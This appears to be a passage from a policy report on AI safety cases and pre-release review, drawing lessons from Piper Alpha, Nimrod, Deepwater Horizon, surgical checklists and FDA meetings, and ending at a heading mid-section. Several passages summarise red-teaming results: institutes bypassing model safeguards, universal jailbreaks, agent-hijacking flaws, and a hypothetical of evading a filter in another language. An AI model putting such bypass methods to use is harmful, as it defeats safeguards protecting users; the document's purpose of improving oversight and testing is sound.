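Engineers in other dangerous industries have decades of experience with documents like this, which they call safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

The best-known safety case regime followed the Piper Alpha disaster. On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the North Sea oil and gas platform and killed 167 people. The night shift had started a pump without knowing that a maintenance crew had removed its safety valve. The platform had a permit system that should have prevented this, and government inspectors had visited weeks earlier. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that the inspections were superficial.

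Cullen's 1990 report recommended that operators analyse the hazards of their own installations and demonstrate to a regulator that they had controlled them. Under regulations made in 1992, offshore operators had to submit a safety case to Britain's Health and Safety Executive, and could not run an installation until the regulator had accepted the case. Cullen wanted operators to have to ask how their own platforms might explode, because an operator can comply with a list of required equipment without doing so. In a later inquiry, into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, he wrote that safety cases were meant to be "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves" (quoted in Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*).

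### Nimrod and the assumption of safety

The Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The defence contractor BAE Systems had written the aircraft's safety case with a Ministry of Defence project team, and another company, QinetiQ, had acted as independent adviser, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

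Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, reported in 2009 that those involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes his verdict that the safety case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers". He concluded that a careful team would have identified the fire risks from a hot-air duct and the in-flight refuelling equipment, and that this would have prevented the loss of XV230 (summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*).

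The assumption was harmful because it changed the purpose of the work. A team that already believes an aircraft is safe will treat an unresolved hazard as unfinished paperwork. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had handed over its work with many hazards still marked "open" or "unclassified", which anyone who read the hazard log could have seen.

Thirty years of safe flying, like 300 clean attempts, is evidence only about conditions similar to those in the record. In-flight refuelling was a later modification, so the flights before it were not evidence that it was safe. An AI developer makes a similar mistake if it treats the uneventful release of its last model as evidence about the safety of a new one that can run code unsupervised.

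Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", presumably so that authors would start by looking for danger. He also wanted them to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* lists these qualities under the acronym SHAPED. "Home-grown" seems the most important for AI, because the engineers who built Heron's interfaces are most likely to remember that one interface has no filter. Britain also changed who reads the safety cases by setting up an independent military aviation regulator on 1 April 2010, according to the MAA External Audit Panel.

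### Walruses in the Gulf of Mexico

In 2009, American regulators approved BP's regional plan for responding to oil spills in the Gulf of Mexico. The wildlife it listed as at risk from a spill included walruses, sea otters and sea lions, none of which live in the Gulf. Other oil companies' approved plans listed some of the same animals, which suggests copying. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed eleven workers, and BP's well leaked for nearly three months.

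The mention of walruses made the plan famous. The error itself did no harm, but it is evidence about who read the plan, since a marine biologist would have noticed it within minutes. Either no competent person read that page, or one did and the regulator approved the plan anyway.

A more serious problem was BP's claim that it could arrange to recover nearly 500,000 barrels of oil a day. The well leaked roughly 60,000 barrels a day at its worst, yet skimming boats collected only about 3% of the oil. American rules let companies calculate recovery capacity from the rated capacity of their equipment, which is a poor guide to how much oil crews can collect from a moving slick in open water. BP's precise figure looked checkable but, like Heron's 97%, lacked test conditions.

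### Warning signs

Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and Safety Cases*, listed the shortcomings of the military safety case regime. A reader can spot some of them from the safety case alone, including bureaucratic length, obscure language and prior assumptions of safety. The reader can uncover others by asking a question or two. These include routine outsourcing, lack of input from the people who operate the equipment, and audits that cover only process.

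Length is the least reliable of these signs, because a powerful model may need a long report. A more reliable sign is detail that belongs to some other system, such as a section on image misuse in the report for a model that handles only text. A reviewer should also be suspicious if every test in a report supports release, or if the developer can't name anything it changed because of writing the report. These signs don't prove that a model is dangerous, but a reviewer with limited time can use them to decide which report to open first.

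### How AI developers' documents measure up

AI developers' documents are especially weak on thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve developers' frameworks with 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored the governance criteria and another scored the rest, each from 0 to 100%, and two more reviewed all the scores for consistency. The weighted totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

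No developer scored above 10% for measurable safeguard thresholds. A commitment to keep the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) below 1% would have counted, but none of the twelve frameworks contained anything like it. Instead, companies referred to "meaningful uplift" to attackers, or to reducing risk to "moderate levels", without defining either. For decisions such as pausing development, most of them used wording like "may consider" or "as appropriate", which is too loose for anyone to show that a company broke its commitment.

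The totals measure how close each framework comes to a deliberately demanding ideal, so 18% doesn't mean that a company does 18% of what it should. The researchers scored what the frameworks promised, which may be better or worse than what the companies do. They also scored whether a commitment existed, not whether it was any good, so a company could earn credit for a capability threshold set far too high. They disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The comparison between companies is more useful than the totals. A framework that combined the best existing commitment on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so developers could improve a great deal by copying one another.

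The example of a 1% jailbreak rate has the same flaw as Heron's clean test, because a company could meet it by testing with weak attackers. A better threshold would specify the attackers' effort, such as no working attack after 200 hours by a team with stated skills and access. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI's framework 90% for explaining how it draws out a model's full abilities in tests, but five of the twelve companies scored zero because they gave no sign of matching their tests to realistic attackers.

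Even a company with a vague framework could give proper evidence when it releases a model, but few companies do, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). The index scores 13 companies on 100 items of information about a flagship model, with one point for each item disclosed. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index, and the researchers compiled the other six with help from an AI agent. Two people scored every item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time, and the companies could then object.

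Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results with the model, and only IBM also provided the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat the risk tests. Three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. Companies have a commercial reason to advertise abilities, while reporting a risk may help someone sue them.

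The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but this is poor evidence that companies became more secretive. Only nine of the 100 items stayed the same, the researchers made several others stricter, and the list of companies changed. Disclosure did decline in some cases. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The index covers flagship models as of May 2025, before California's law took effect, so it is more useful as a baseline than as evidence of how well current rules work.

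None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. If Heron's developer had trained the model to refuse the same prompts that its testers later used, a perfect score would show only that the training worked on those prompts, and the model might still comply if an attacker rephrased them.

Shen and colleagues explain why adding this item to a form wouldn't be enough. They find three fallacies in laws on training data: legislators require the wrong information, neglect to check it, and assume that publishing it will change what companies do. The paper makes an argument and contains no new measurements, but its method is useful for drafting a form. For each aim, the researchers work out the least information that would achieve it and how somebody could verify that information.

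A developer could address test overlap by describing how it removed test questions from its training data. To check the description, a reviewer would need to ask whether particular questions were in the data and have access to the data to confirm the answers. Studying the model's behaviour is a weak substitute, because models can sometimes reproduce a passage that was never in their training data. Shen and colleagues therefore advise lawmakers not to require statements that nobody can verify, unless they also create a way to verify them.

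A reviewer also needs a developer's commitments to stay the same, or at least to change openly. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of safety frameworks at seven companies. For eight of the revisions, the company had published a changelog or announcement. Of the 392 material changes in those eight, 64% were "silent", meaning that the company didn't specify there which commitment had changed and in what direction. The silent share falls to 30% if mentioning only the general type of commitment counts as disclosure.

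Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies did not mention 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Google DeepMind, for example, had set one threshold at "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" the pace of AI research. It deleted the figure but announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

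Zhu did most of the coding with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and settled disputed cases himself. No other person coded the changes independently. When two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty changes, they often disagreed with him about whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change. The 64% figure is less reliable than the 30% figure because only the 64% figure depends on that distinction. Claude's role in classifying Anthropic's own revisions, which supplied 165 of the 392 changes, is also a little awkward, although Anthropic's results were close to the average.

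### Templates and free-form arguments

A template would force developers to fill in the five parts of a checkable claim, and there is some evidence that companies disclose more when given a form. In 2024, when companies were first asked to report on the transparency index's 100 items, they each published new information on an average of 16.6 items. Shen and colleagues recommend a common format and a single website for all submissions. They point to California's privacy disclosures, which had no standard format and which critics called "functionally useless". A reviewer can also compare reports from six developers much faster if the number of attempts is always in the same place.

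But companies can be as vague on a form as in an essay. In Zhu's data, 61% of changes were silent when companies published an itemised list and 70% when they wrote ordinary prose, but with only eight revisions, that gap could easily be chance. The number of items seemed to matter more than the format or the length. Microsoft listed six items for 21 material changes, and 86% of the changes were silent.

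For revisions, a redline (a copy of the document with every edit marked) avoids most of this. Zhu examined one Anthropic revision that came with both a redline and written summaries. The redline showed all five material changes, but the summaries left out two. California requires a justification for material changes and the EU Code requires a changelog, but neither requires a list of every changed commitment. Zhu proposes requiring one, which would take a developer very little work. Important changes can be hard to find in a redline with hundreds of trivial edits, so the developer should also mark them and state whether each one strengthens or weakens a commitment.

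The better objection to templates is that their drafters can ask only about dangers they already know. Stelling and colleagues gave nine of the twelve companies zero for their processes to find unfamiliar risks, and the other three 10% or less. A form with boxes for biology, hacking and loss of control would do nothing to correct this. Cullen wanted operators to base their arguments on their own hazards for much the same reason, though the Nimrod case shows that people can write a free-form argument as thoughtlessly as they fill in a form.

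A sensible compromise is to fix the format of each claim but not of the overall argument. The developer would complete the five parts for every major test, then explain in its own words why the results show that the risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues describe three arguments that AI safety cases typically use: that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would contain it, or that it is unlikely to attempt harm. The developer should state which one it relies on, because a reviewer would test each differently. If the developer argues that Heron can't help with dangerous biology, the reviewer should switch the filter off and try to draw out the model's full ability, whereas if it relies on the filter, the reviewer should try to defeat it.

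### Redacting without hiding the claim

Some details that would make a submission checkable would also make it dangerous. If one of Heron's testers had succeeded, the transcript might contain usable instructions for making a pathogen. Wan and colleagues count a risk test as reproducible only if the company publishes its code and prompts, which would be unwise for many weapons tests. Reasonable caution is therefore part of the reason only IBM met this standard.

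Security is a much weaker reason for withholding the number of attempts, the testers' qualifications or the threshold. Companies may also overestimate the danger of disclosure. Eight of the 13 companies in the transparency index described their measures against theft of the model, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason to withhold other information. Wan and colleagues believe that disclosing this level of detail does little or no harm to security.

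The list of untested conditions is harder to publish safely, because attackers can read it too. If Heron's developer announced that nobody had tested the filter in Portuguese, someone would soon try to get past it in Portuguese. The developer could give reviewers the full list and publish only its general categories until the tests are complete.

Publishing a redacted version works only if a reviewer has a right to the full one. In February 2025, xAI's framework committed the company to having outside experts test its safeguards. By August, Stelling and colleagues report, xAI had replaced this with a statement that it "may" give unredacted versions of its publications to vetted testers or government agencies. Readers of the public version therefore can't assume that anyone else has checked the rest.

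When a developer removes something, it should leave a label in its place that gives the kind of material, the claim it supports and who holds the original. A reader can learn what is missing and whom to ask from "Twelve transcripts supporting the result for the business interface, held by the AI Office", but she learns almost nothing from "Redacted for security".

The developer could also publish a digital fingerprint of the full document, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. Zhu recorded one for each file in his collection. He had good reason to preserve old versions, because Anthropic had withdrawn three earlier texts of a compliance framework while its changelog still described them, so readers could no longer check the description. If Heron's developer published a fingerprint on 1 June, an investigator who obtained the full report two years later could tell whether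 anyone had since added the unfiltered interface to the list of untested items. The fingerprint could not show that the report was true.

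## Holding mandatory briefings

A structured briefing is a required meeting with a fixed agenda, at which the developer explains a model's risks and answers questions. A digital fingerprint can show that nobody has changed a report, but a reader who doubts a claim in it still has to ask someone, and the briefing gives her the chance to do so.

Heron's developer admitted in its checkable report that it hadn't tested copies of the model that customers train further. Suppose an official asks at a briefing when customers will be able to train their own copies. The safety lead thinks the feature is coming in the autumn, but the product manager says it goes live on 1 June with everything else. Neither was hiding anything, but nobody had connected the missing tests with the launch date.

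The same meeting could easily consist of forty slides from the developer and no questions from the official, with the product manager absent. Either version would satisfy a law that requires only that the developer brief the agency.

A government could find out which kind of meeting a mandate produces by choosing at random which releases need a briefing, but there are too few releases for this to work soon. Suppose one model in ten is released with a serious fault, and briefings would cut that to one in twenty. A trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 430 releases with a briefing and another 430 without, which a handful of frontier developers won't produce for a long time. The comparison group would also include some briefings, since developers sometimes talk to officials without being required to, as OpenAI did when it previewed GPT-5.6 to the US government.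 Surgery is a much better place to look for evidence, because surgeons in a single Canadian province perform more than 100,000 operations in three months.

### A briefing in the operating room

In 2008 the World Health Organization introduced a 19-item surgical safety checklist, which the team goes through aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room. Most items confirm a fact, such as the patient's identity or allergies, but a few require people to share information with one another. Everyone gives their name and role, the surgeon describes the critical steps and the likely blood loss, and the anaesthetist and nurses raise their concerns. The surgeon has to think about the operation to say where it might go wrong, whereas confirming a name takes seconds.

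The comparison with AI is imperfect because everyone on a surgical team wants the patient to recover, while a developer and a regulator have partly opposed interests. If compulsory briefings disappoint in surgery, they will probably be even harder to run with a company that wants to launch on time.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reported the pilot that made the checklist famous. The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 afterward, at eight hospitals in cities as different as Seattle and Ifakara, Tanzania. The share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and the death rate from 1.5% to 0.8%.

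Each of the eight hospitals had a local leader for the project, the support of its management and a full-time data collector. The researchers visited every site and told the local leaders where their hospitals were weak. None of the hospitals had held formal team briefings before.

Results from individual hospitals suggest that complications fell for more than one reason. At one hospital in a poorer country, the complication rate fell from 21.4% to 5.5%. Staff there had been giving preventive antibiotics correctly to about 30% of the patients who needed them. This rose to 96%, and surgical-site infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Better use of antibiotics could explain most of the improvement. At a hospital in a richer country, staff were already taking all six tracked safety steps with 94% of patients, and that figure didn't change, but complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The new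 briefings might explain this, but the researchers couldn't measure how often teams held them.

The pilot also had no control group, so anything else that changed during the year could have contributed. One possible factor is the Hawthorne effect, people's tendency to perform better when they know that someone is studying them. Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the room made no difference to the results. But the teams without an observer were filling in the study's data sheets, so they also knew about the study.

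### Ontario makes it compulsory

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of operations before each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with three months afterwards. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

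The mandate may still have saved some lives, since the data are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. The result for complications is much clearer, because the data rule out a reduction of more than about 10%, well below the 36% reported in the pilot.

The hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations between April and June 2010, and in at least 98% after that. A coordinator at each hospital, often an operating-room nurse, typically decided whether a team had completed it. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted these figures in an editorial published with the study, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* (2014).

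His doubts were reasonable. *Implementing a surgical checklist* (Levy, Senter and Hawkins, 2012) describes a children's hospital whose records showed full completion of the checklist before the first cut. Observers watched 142 operations there and found that no team went through every item. On average, teams completed four of the thirteen. The researchers blamed the way the hospital had introduced the checklist. The study covered only one hospital, outside Ontario, but it is a clear case of ceremonial compliance.

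A hurried briefing can still be worth holding. At another American hospital, observers saw teams cover about seven of eleven items on average, and most took a minute or less. The teams identified a problem in 7% of operations, and in one case they avoided operating on the wrong part of the body.

### A randomised trial in Norway

*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, by Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, had the strongest design of these studies. It reported a stepped-wedge trial, in which every group eventually gets the treatment but the groups start in a random order, so researchers can compare those that have started with those still waiting. The groups were five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals, and a new one began using the checklist every three to four weeks.

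Complications followed 19.9% of operations before the checklist and 11.5% with it. The death rate fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, a difference that chance could explain.

The 11.5% covers only the 2,263 operations in which the team completed all three parts of the checklist. Teams may be more likely to skip a checklist when an operation is urgent or already going badly, which would make the completed cases look safer than they should. Across all 3,083 operations after the checklist was introduced, the figure is 12.4%, so most of the improvement remains.

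Those two figures also imply that complications followed about 15% of the 820 operations in which the team did only part of the checklist or none of it, still well below 19.9%. Perhaps doing part of the checklist helps, or something else had changed. The mix of patients certainly had. Orthopaedic operations rose from 33% of the total to 55%, and they carry a much lower risk of complications than heart and chest surgery. Haugen and colleagues adjusted for this and for the passage of time, and still found that operations without the checklist had nearly twice the odds of a complication.

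I would trust the direction of this result more than its size. — 

The trial was small, covering five specialties at two hospitals, and the researchers didn't calculate how strongly results within a specialty were correlated, so the real uncertainty is probably wider than the published range. But its records of checklist use are believable. Nurses recorded full use in 73% of operations, which is more plausible than Ontario's 98%.

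### Why the mandate did less than the pilot

Ontario's patients were at lower risk, which left less room for improvement. About 61% of them went home the same day, compared with about 10% in the pilot. But Urbach and colleagues also found no statistically significant change in death rates in two groups with plenty of room for improvement. The rate went from 1.71% to 1.58% among patients who stayed in hospital, and from 4.51% to 4.12% among emergency cases.

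Poor data is another possible explanation, because the Ontario study counted complications using administrative records, which omit some of them. But Haugen and colleagues also used routine hospital codes and found a large effect, and hospitals are unlikely to miscount deaths.

The pilot may have overestimated the benefit. Urbach and colleagues point out that some of the thousands of hospitals that have adopted checklists will improve by chance, and that those are the ones likely to publish. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes several disappointing results. In a British study of 965 orthopaedic patients, for instance, complications fell from 8.5% to 7.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

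Many people explain the Ontario result by saying that teams didn't really use the checklist. Urbach and colleagues accept that this is possible, and they cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a mandatory checklist in only 39% of operations. Deaths there fell only among patients whose teams had completed it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because patients whose teams skipped the checklist had 57% higher odds of dying than patients treated before it existed. Skipping a new form can't make an operation more dangerous than it used to be. Teams were presumably skipping it more often with the sickest patients, which would also make results look better in the cases where they completed it.

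Training might matter more than the checklist itself. *Another Success for the Safe Surgery Checklist* (Patient Safety Solutions, 2017) describes a study in which adverse events followed 23.6% of earlier operations, 15.9% of operations by teams that had only been trained, and 8.2% of those where the team also used a checklist. But the review of 25 studies includes an American programme of team training, monitoring and coaching, covering nearly 7,000 patients, in which deaths went from 0.9% to 1.0%. Infections after bowel surgery halved, but infections overall hardly changed.

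Or perhaps the checklist works only in hospitals that want it. South Carolina ran a voluntary programme, and in 2017 a team led by Alex Haynes, who had also led the pilot, published the results. In the 14 hospitals that finished the programme, deaths within 30 days of surgery fell from about 3.4% to 2.8% between 2010 and 2013. In the state's 44 other hospitals, they rose from about 3.5% to 3.7%. Death rates in the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, which makes the comparison more convincing. But hospitals that finish a long voluntary programme are probably well run in other ways too. Results from Ontario are also some evidence against the idea, because hospitals that adopted the checklist early, and were presumably keener, did no better than those that waited.

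It seems most likely that the pilot overstated the benefit, and that teams then lost much of the real benefit under the mandate because they rushed or skipped the discussions. This is partly a guess, since nobody observed Ontario's operating rooms for the study. In an article published by Longwoods, people who had helped introduce the checklist across Canada reject the study's conclusions altogether. They had a stake in the outcome, but they had also seen more of the hospitals than most people.

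Ontario's reporting system showed near-total success while patients' outcomes barely changed. For an AI regulator, that mismatch matters more than its uncertain cause, because an agency that counts the briefings it has held could produce an equally good record without learning anything about a model.

### Counselling after the choice has gone

An honest and thorough meeting can also come too late. Since 2005, American law has required most individuals to see an approved credit counsellor within the 180 days before they file for bankruptcy, partly so that some will find an alternative. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the requirement in 2007 and concluded that its value was unclear. By the time most clients spoke to a counsellor, their finances were so bad that they had no realistic alternative to bankruptcy.

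The auditors had little data on what happened to clients afterwards, so they couldn't measure how many people the session had helped. Their explanation is still plausible, because a counsellor who meets someone the week before she files can do little except issue the certificate. A year earlier, the counsellor might have helped her renegotiate a loan.

A developer can always delay a release, but changing course gets harder as the date approaches. If officials first hear about Heron on 29 May, the company will already have briefed journalists, signed contracts with customers and moved its safety engineers on to the next model. Officials would then need to find a very serious problem to change the plan.

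### How the FDA meets drug companies

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) starts much earlier. It meets with drug companies at several points in a drug's development, including before the large, expensive final trials. If the FDA thinks a trial will measure the wrong thing, the company can redesign it before enrolling thousands of patients.

The preparation for FDA meetings is as useful a model as their timing. A company normally requests the meeting and sends a background package with a list of specific questions. The FDA sends preliminary written answers before the meeting, so the two sides can spend it on their remaining disagreements. Afterwards, the FDA issues official minutes. Most of these meetings are voluntary, but companies have a strong reason to come prepared, because the same agency will later decide whether they may sell the drug.

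In 2012, Congress passed PDUFA V, the fifth version of the law under which drug companies help pay for FDA reviews. The FDA then began a programme of scheduled contact with companies during its reviews of most novel drugs. The programme includes a meeting before the company submits its application, an update halfway through the review, and a meeting near the end about the problems that reviewers still see. Eastern Research Group, a consultancy that the FDA commissioned to assess the programme independently, reported that the FDA approved more applications in the first round of review than in earlier years.

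That is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the meetings improved scrutiny. The programme also gave reviewers more time, and the drugs may have been different. Even if the meetings did raise the approval rate, the reason could be that companies fixed problems sooner, or that reviewers who had spent a year talking to a company found it harder to reject its drug. An AI agency should worry about the second possibility, especially if it meets the same few developers every few months.

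### An agenda for an AI briefing

The evidence supports some features of a good briefing better than others. The agenda below uses Heron's timetable, with testing complete on 24 April and release planned for 1 June. The exact dates are all based on judgement.

| Item | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The meeting takes place on 7 May, while the developer can still change its plans | The bankruptcy findings, and FDA practice |
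| Papers | The developer sends the model report and the full list of untested conditions by 27 April | FDA practice; no study isolates its effect |
| Questions | The reviewer sends up to ten questions by 4 May and can ask others on the day | Judgement, adapted from FDA practice |
| Attendance | The people who ran the tests, the product manager and the executive who decides on release; for the agency, someone able to challenge the tests | Judgement |
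| Dissent | Each person states their greatest remaining concern, and the minutes record disagreements | The surgical checklist asks for concerns by profession; the pilot could not measure the effect |
| Written answers | The developer answers every open question in writing by 14 May | Judgement, with FDA minutes as a precedent |
| Named respondent | The executive states by 21 May what the company will change, or why it will change nothing | Judgement, with some support from a children's hospital |

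In an AI briefing, the reviewer should set the questions because the reviewer wants the answers. Drug companies usually choose the questions at the FDA for the same reason. An AI developer that controls the agenda can fill the time with the tests it did best on. A limit of ten questions is arbitrary, but without a limit an agency may send a hundred, and the developer's lawyers will answer them all in the same careful style.

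The useful facts are often spread among several people, so it matters who attends. The safety lead couldn't have told the official when customers would be able to train their own copies of Heron, because she had the date wrong. Companies will be tempted to send a government-relations team, who are experienced in meetings but have never run a test. A rule could require the developer to bring, for each test in the report, at least one person who carried it out. The rule should probably let lawyers attend but not answer technical questions.

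Asking for dissent is the part of the briefing most likely to become a formality. An engineer sitting beside her manager may well say she has no concerns even if she does. The agency could let people send a private note after the meeting. It could also ask what would worry them most if the test results turned out to be wrong, which is easier to answer without sounding disloyal. None of the surgical studies shows that either idea works.

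Written answers protect both sides, because people misremember conversations and a developer can retract an employee's spoken remark more easily than a written answer. California's penalty for misleading statements about catastrophic risk also gives the company a reason to check written answers before sending them.

The case for naming a respondent comes partly from a children's hospital that had struggled to get its teams to use the surgical checklist. ECRI (2014) reports that staff had expected the surgeon to lead it, but nobody had specified the surgeon's role. The hospital defined what it expected, adapted the checklist to its needs and standardised how teams carried it out. Over two years, adherence rose from 30% to 96% of operations. Several things changed at once, so nobody can say how much the clearer roles contributed, and better adherence doesn't guarantee healthier patients.

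Even where an agency can't stop a release, the named executive has to make a decision that she might otherwise have left to the schedule. For Heron, her reply on 21 May could say only that customers won't be able to train their own copies until her team has tested some.

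## How governments have reviewed AI models before release

Heron's executive promised in May that customers wouldn't be able to train their own copies of the model until her team had tested some trained copies. The official at the briefing couldn't check whether those tests were any good, because everything she knew about Heron came from its developer. With access to the model, she could have trained a copy herself and seen whether it still refused dangerous requests.

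Some governments have had that kind of access since 2024, mostly by asking for it, while others rely on documents. The table compares five regimes on the same questions.

| Regime | What reviewers could see | How long they had | What they found | What changed | What the public can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reporting duty, 2023 to 2025 | Companies' reports on training, security and tests | No fixed period | Nothing published | Nothing known | Almost nothing |
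| British and American testing institutes | The model, sometimes with safeguards off | Days or weeks | Weak safeguards and software flaws | Several repairs, by the companies' own accounts | Some reports, but none from the US institute since mid-2026 |
| US federal review since June 2026 | The model, if the developer offers it | Up to 30 days | Secret | One withdrawal and one restricted launch | Dates and officials' statements |
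| China's filing system | Test results, question lists and the service | Often months | Mostly forbidden political content | Filters and retraining before launch | A list of approved services |
| EU AI Office | The developer's framework and model report | No fixed period | Little known | Little known | Very little |

### Reports to Washington, 2023 to 2025

In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry, to require reports from any company that was training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The company had to tell the Commerce Department its plans, who held the model's weights, how it protected them, and the results of its red-team tests, in which people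 attack a model to find its weaknesses. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

The duty to report began at the planning stage, so officials could learn about a model many months before release, much earlier than under any of the state laws. But the order gave them no right to test the model or power to hold it back, and it didn't specify what Commerce should do after reading a report.

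In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly and given companies 30 days to answer follow-up questions. It expected the rule to cover no more than fifteen companies. The department never finalized the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025.

The reporting duty had operated for about a year. Probably no model released in that time exceeded 10^26 operations, so companies would mostly have reported plans. The department never published an account of the reports or of any question it asked about them, so the episode is poor evidence for or against such duties. The order also produced a small testing unit inside the Commerce Department, which outlasted the reporting duty. The government has since renamed the unit, as the journalist Sanger (2026) points out in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era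 model*.

### What the testing institutes found

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. The British one became the AI Security Institute in 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Neither has a legal right to see a model. Leading developers had agreed at a summit at Bletchley Park that governments should test models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that only Google DeepMind had allowed the British institute anything close to pre-release testing.

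Access improved later in 2024, and that November the two institutes published their first joint report, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested its knowledge of biology, its hacking and programming abilities, and its safeguards. The American team gave it 40 public hacking challenges, of which it solved 32.5%, slightly fewer than the best comparison model. Both teams found they could get round the safeguards most of the time.

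Anthropic had released the model four weeks before the report came out. The institutes had tested it before the release, so the company could have acted on the results, but the report didn't describe any changes the company made. The second joint report, on OpenAI's o1, appeared about two weeks after that model's release. The institutes warned in both reports that they had limited time and resources, and that nobody should take the results as a verdict on whether the model was safe.

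By 2025 there was better evidence that testing could change a product. In September, OpenAI said CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacked the agent could have taken control of the user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had seen an early version, but it found these flaws after the launch, so the discovery couldn't have affected the release decision.

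The British institute had meanwhile attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI gave the testers versions of its models without the usual refusals, its internal policies, and the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations. An outsider with only the public product would have learned much less in the same time. Anthropic wrote that an attack found by government testers led it to restructure its safeguards, when it might otherwise have only blocked one prompt.

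These accounts come from the companies, which chose what to disclose. They are still fairly believable, because a company gains little by inventing a flaw in its own product. But outsiders don't know how many findings the companies received and did not act on.

In a December 2025 report on trends, the British institute wrote that it had found universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests, in every system it had tested. But finding them had become harder. For biological misuse, experts took about ten minutes to find one in one model and more than seven hours in another released six months later. A reviewer could hold a developer to this kind of measure, which came from people who had carried out the attacks themselves.

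CAISI, the American institute, was still expanding on 5 May 2026, when the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would give it new models before deployment. It had by then done about 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul. OpenAI confirmed that it had supplied GPT-5.5 before its launch. The government didn't disclose which other models it had tested. Within a week it had removed the announcement from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

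### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

The announcement disappeared while the White House was working on a different plan. In April, Anthropic had revealed Mythos, a model unusually good at exploiting software vulnerabilities, and limited its first release to partners who could use it to secure important systems. Officials drafted an order that would have given the government 90 days of access to such models. Trump abandoned that draft in May, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30 day government access*, and signed a 30-day version on 2 June.

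The signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks and a voluntary framework for developers. The process will include a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency designates a model as a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early.

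The developer may provide access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". News reports have often shortened this to 30 days before release, which leaves out the partners. If a company gives partners a model six weeks before selling it to everyone, officials could have it for about ten weeks before the public does. But "up to" sets no minimum, so a company that gave officials the model one day before releasing it to partners would also fit the description.

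On paper, this gives reviewers a stronger position than any of the three state laws, because officials can run their own tests before the release is decided. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the threshold depends only on hacking ability. A model like Heron, whose trouble was with biology, could therefore fall outside the process. The order also lets officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", and it doesn't specify what should happen if they find a fault.

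Section 3(c) rules out reading "this section" as authority for a mandatory licence or preclearance. It does not restrict the other laws the government can use.

### Export controls and the first two cases

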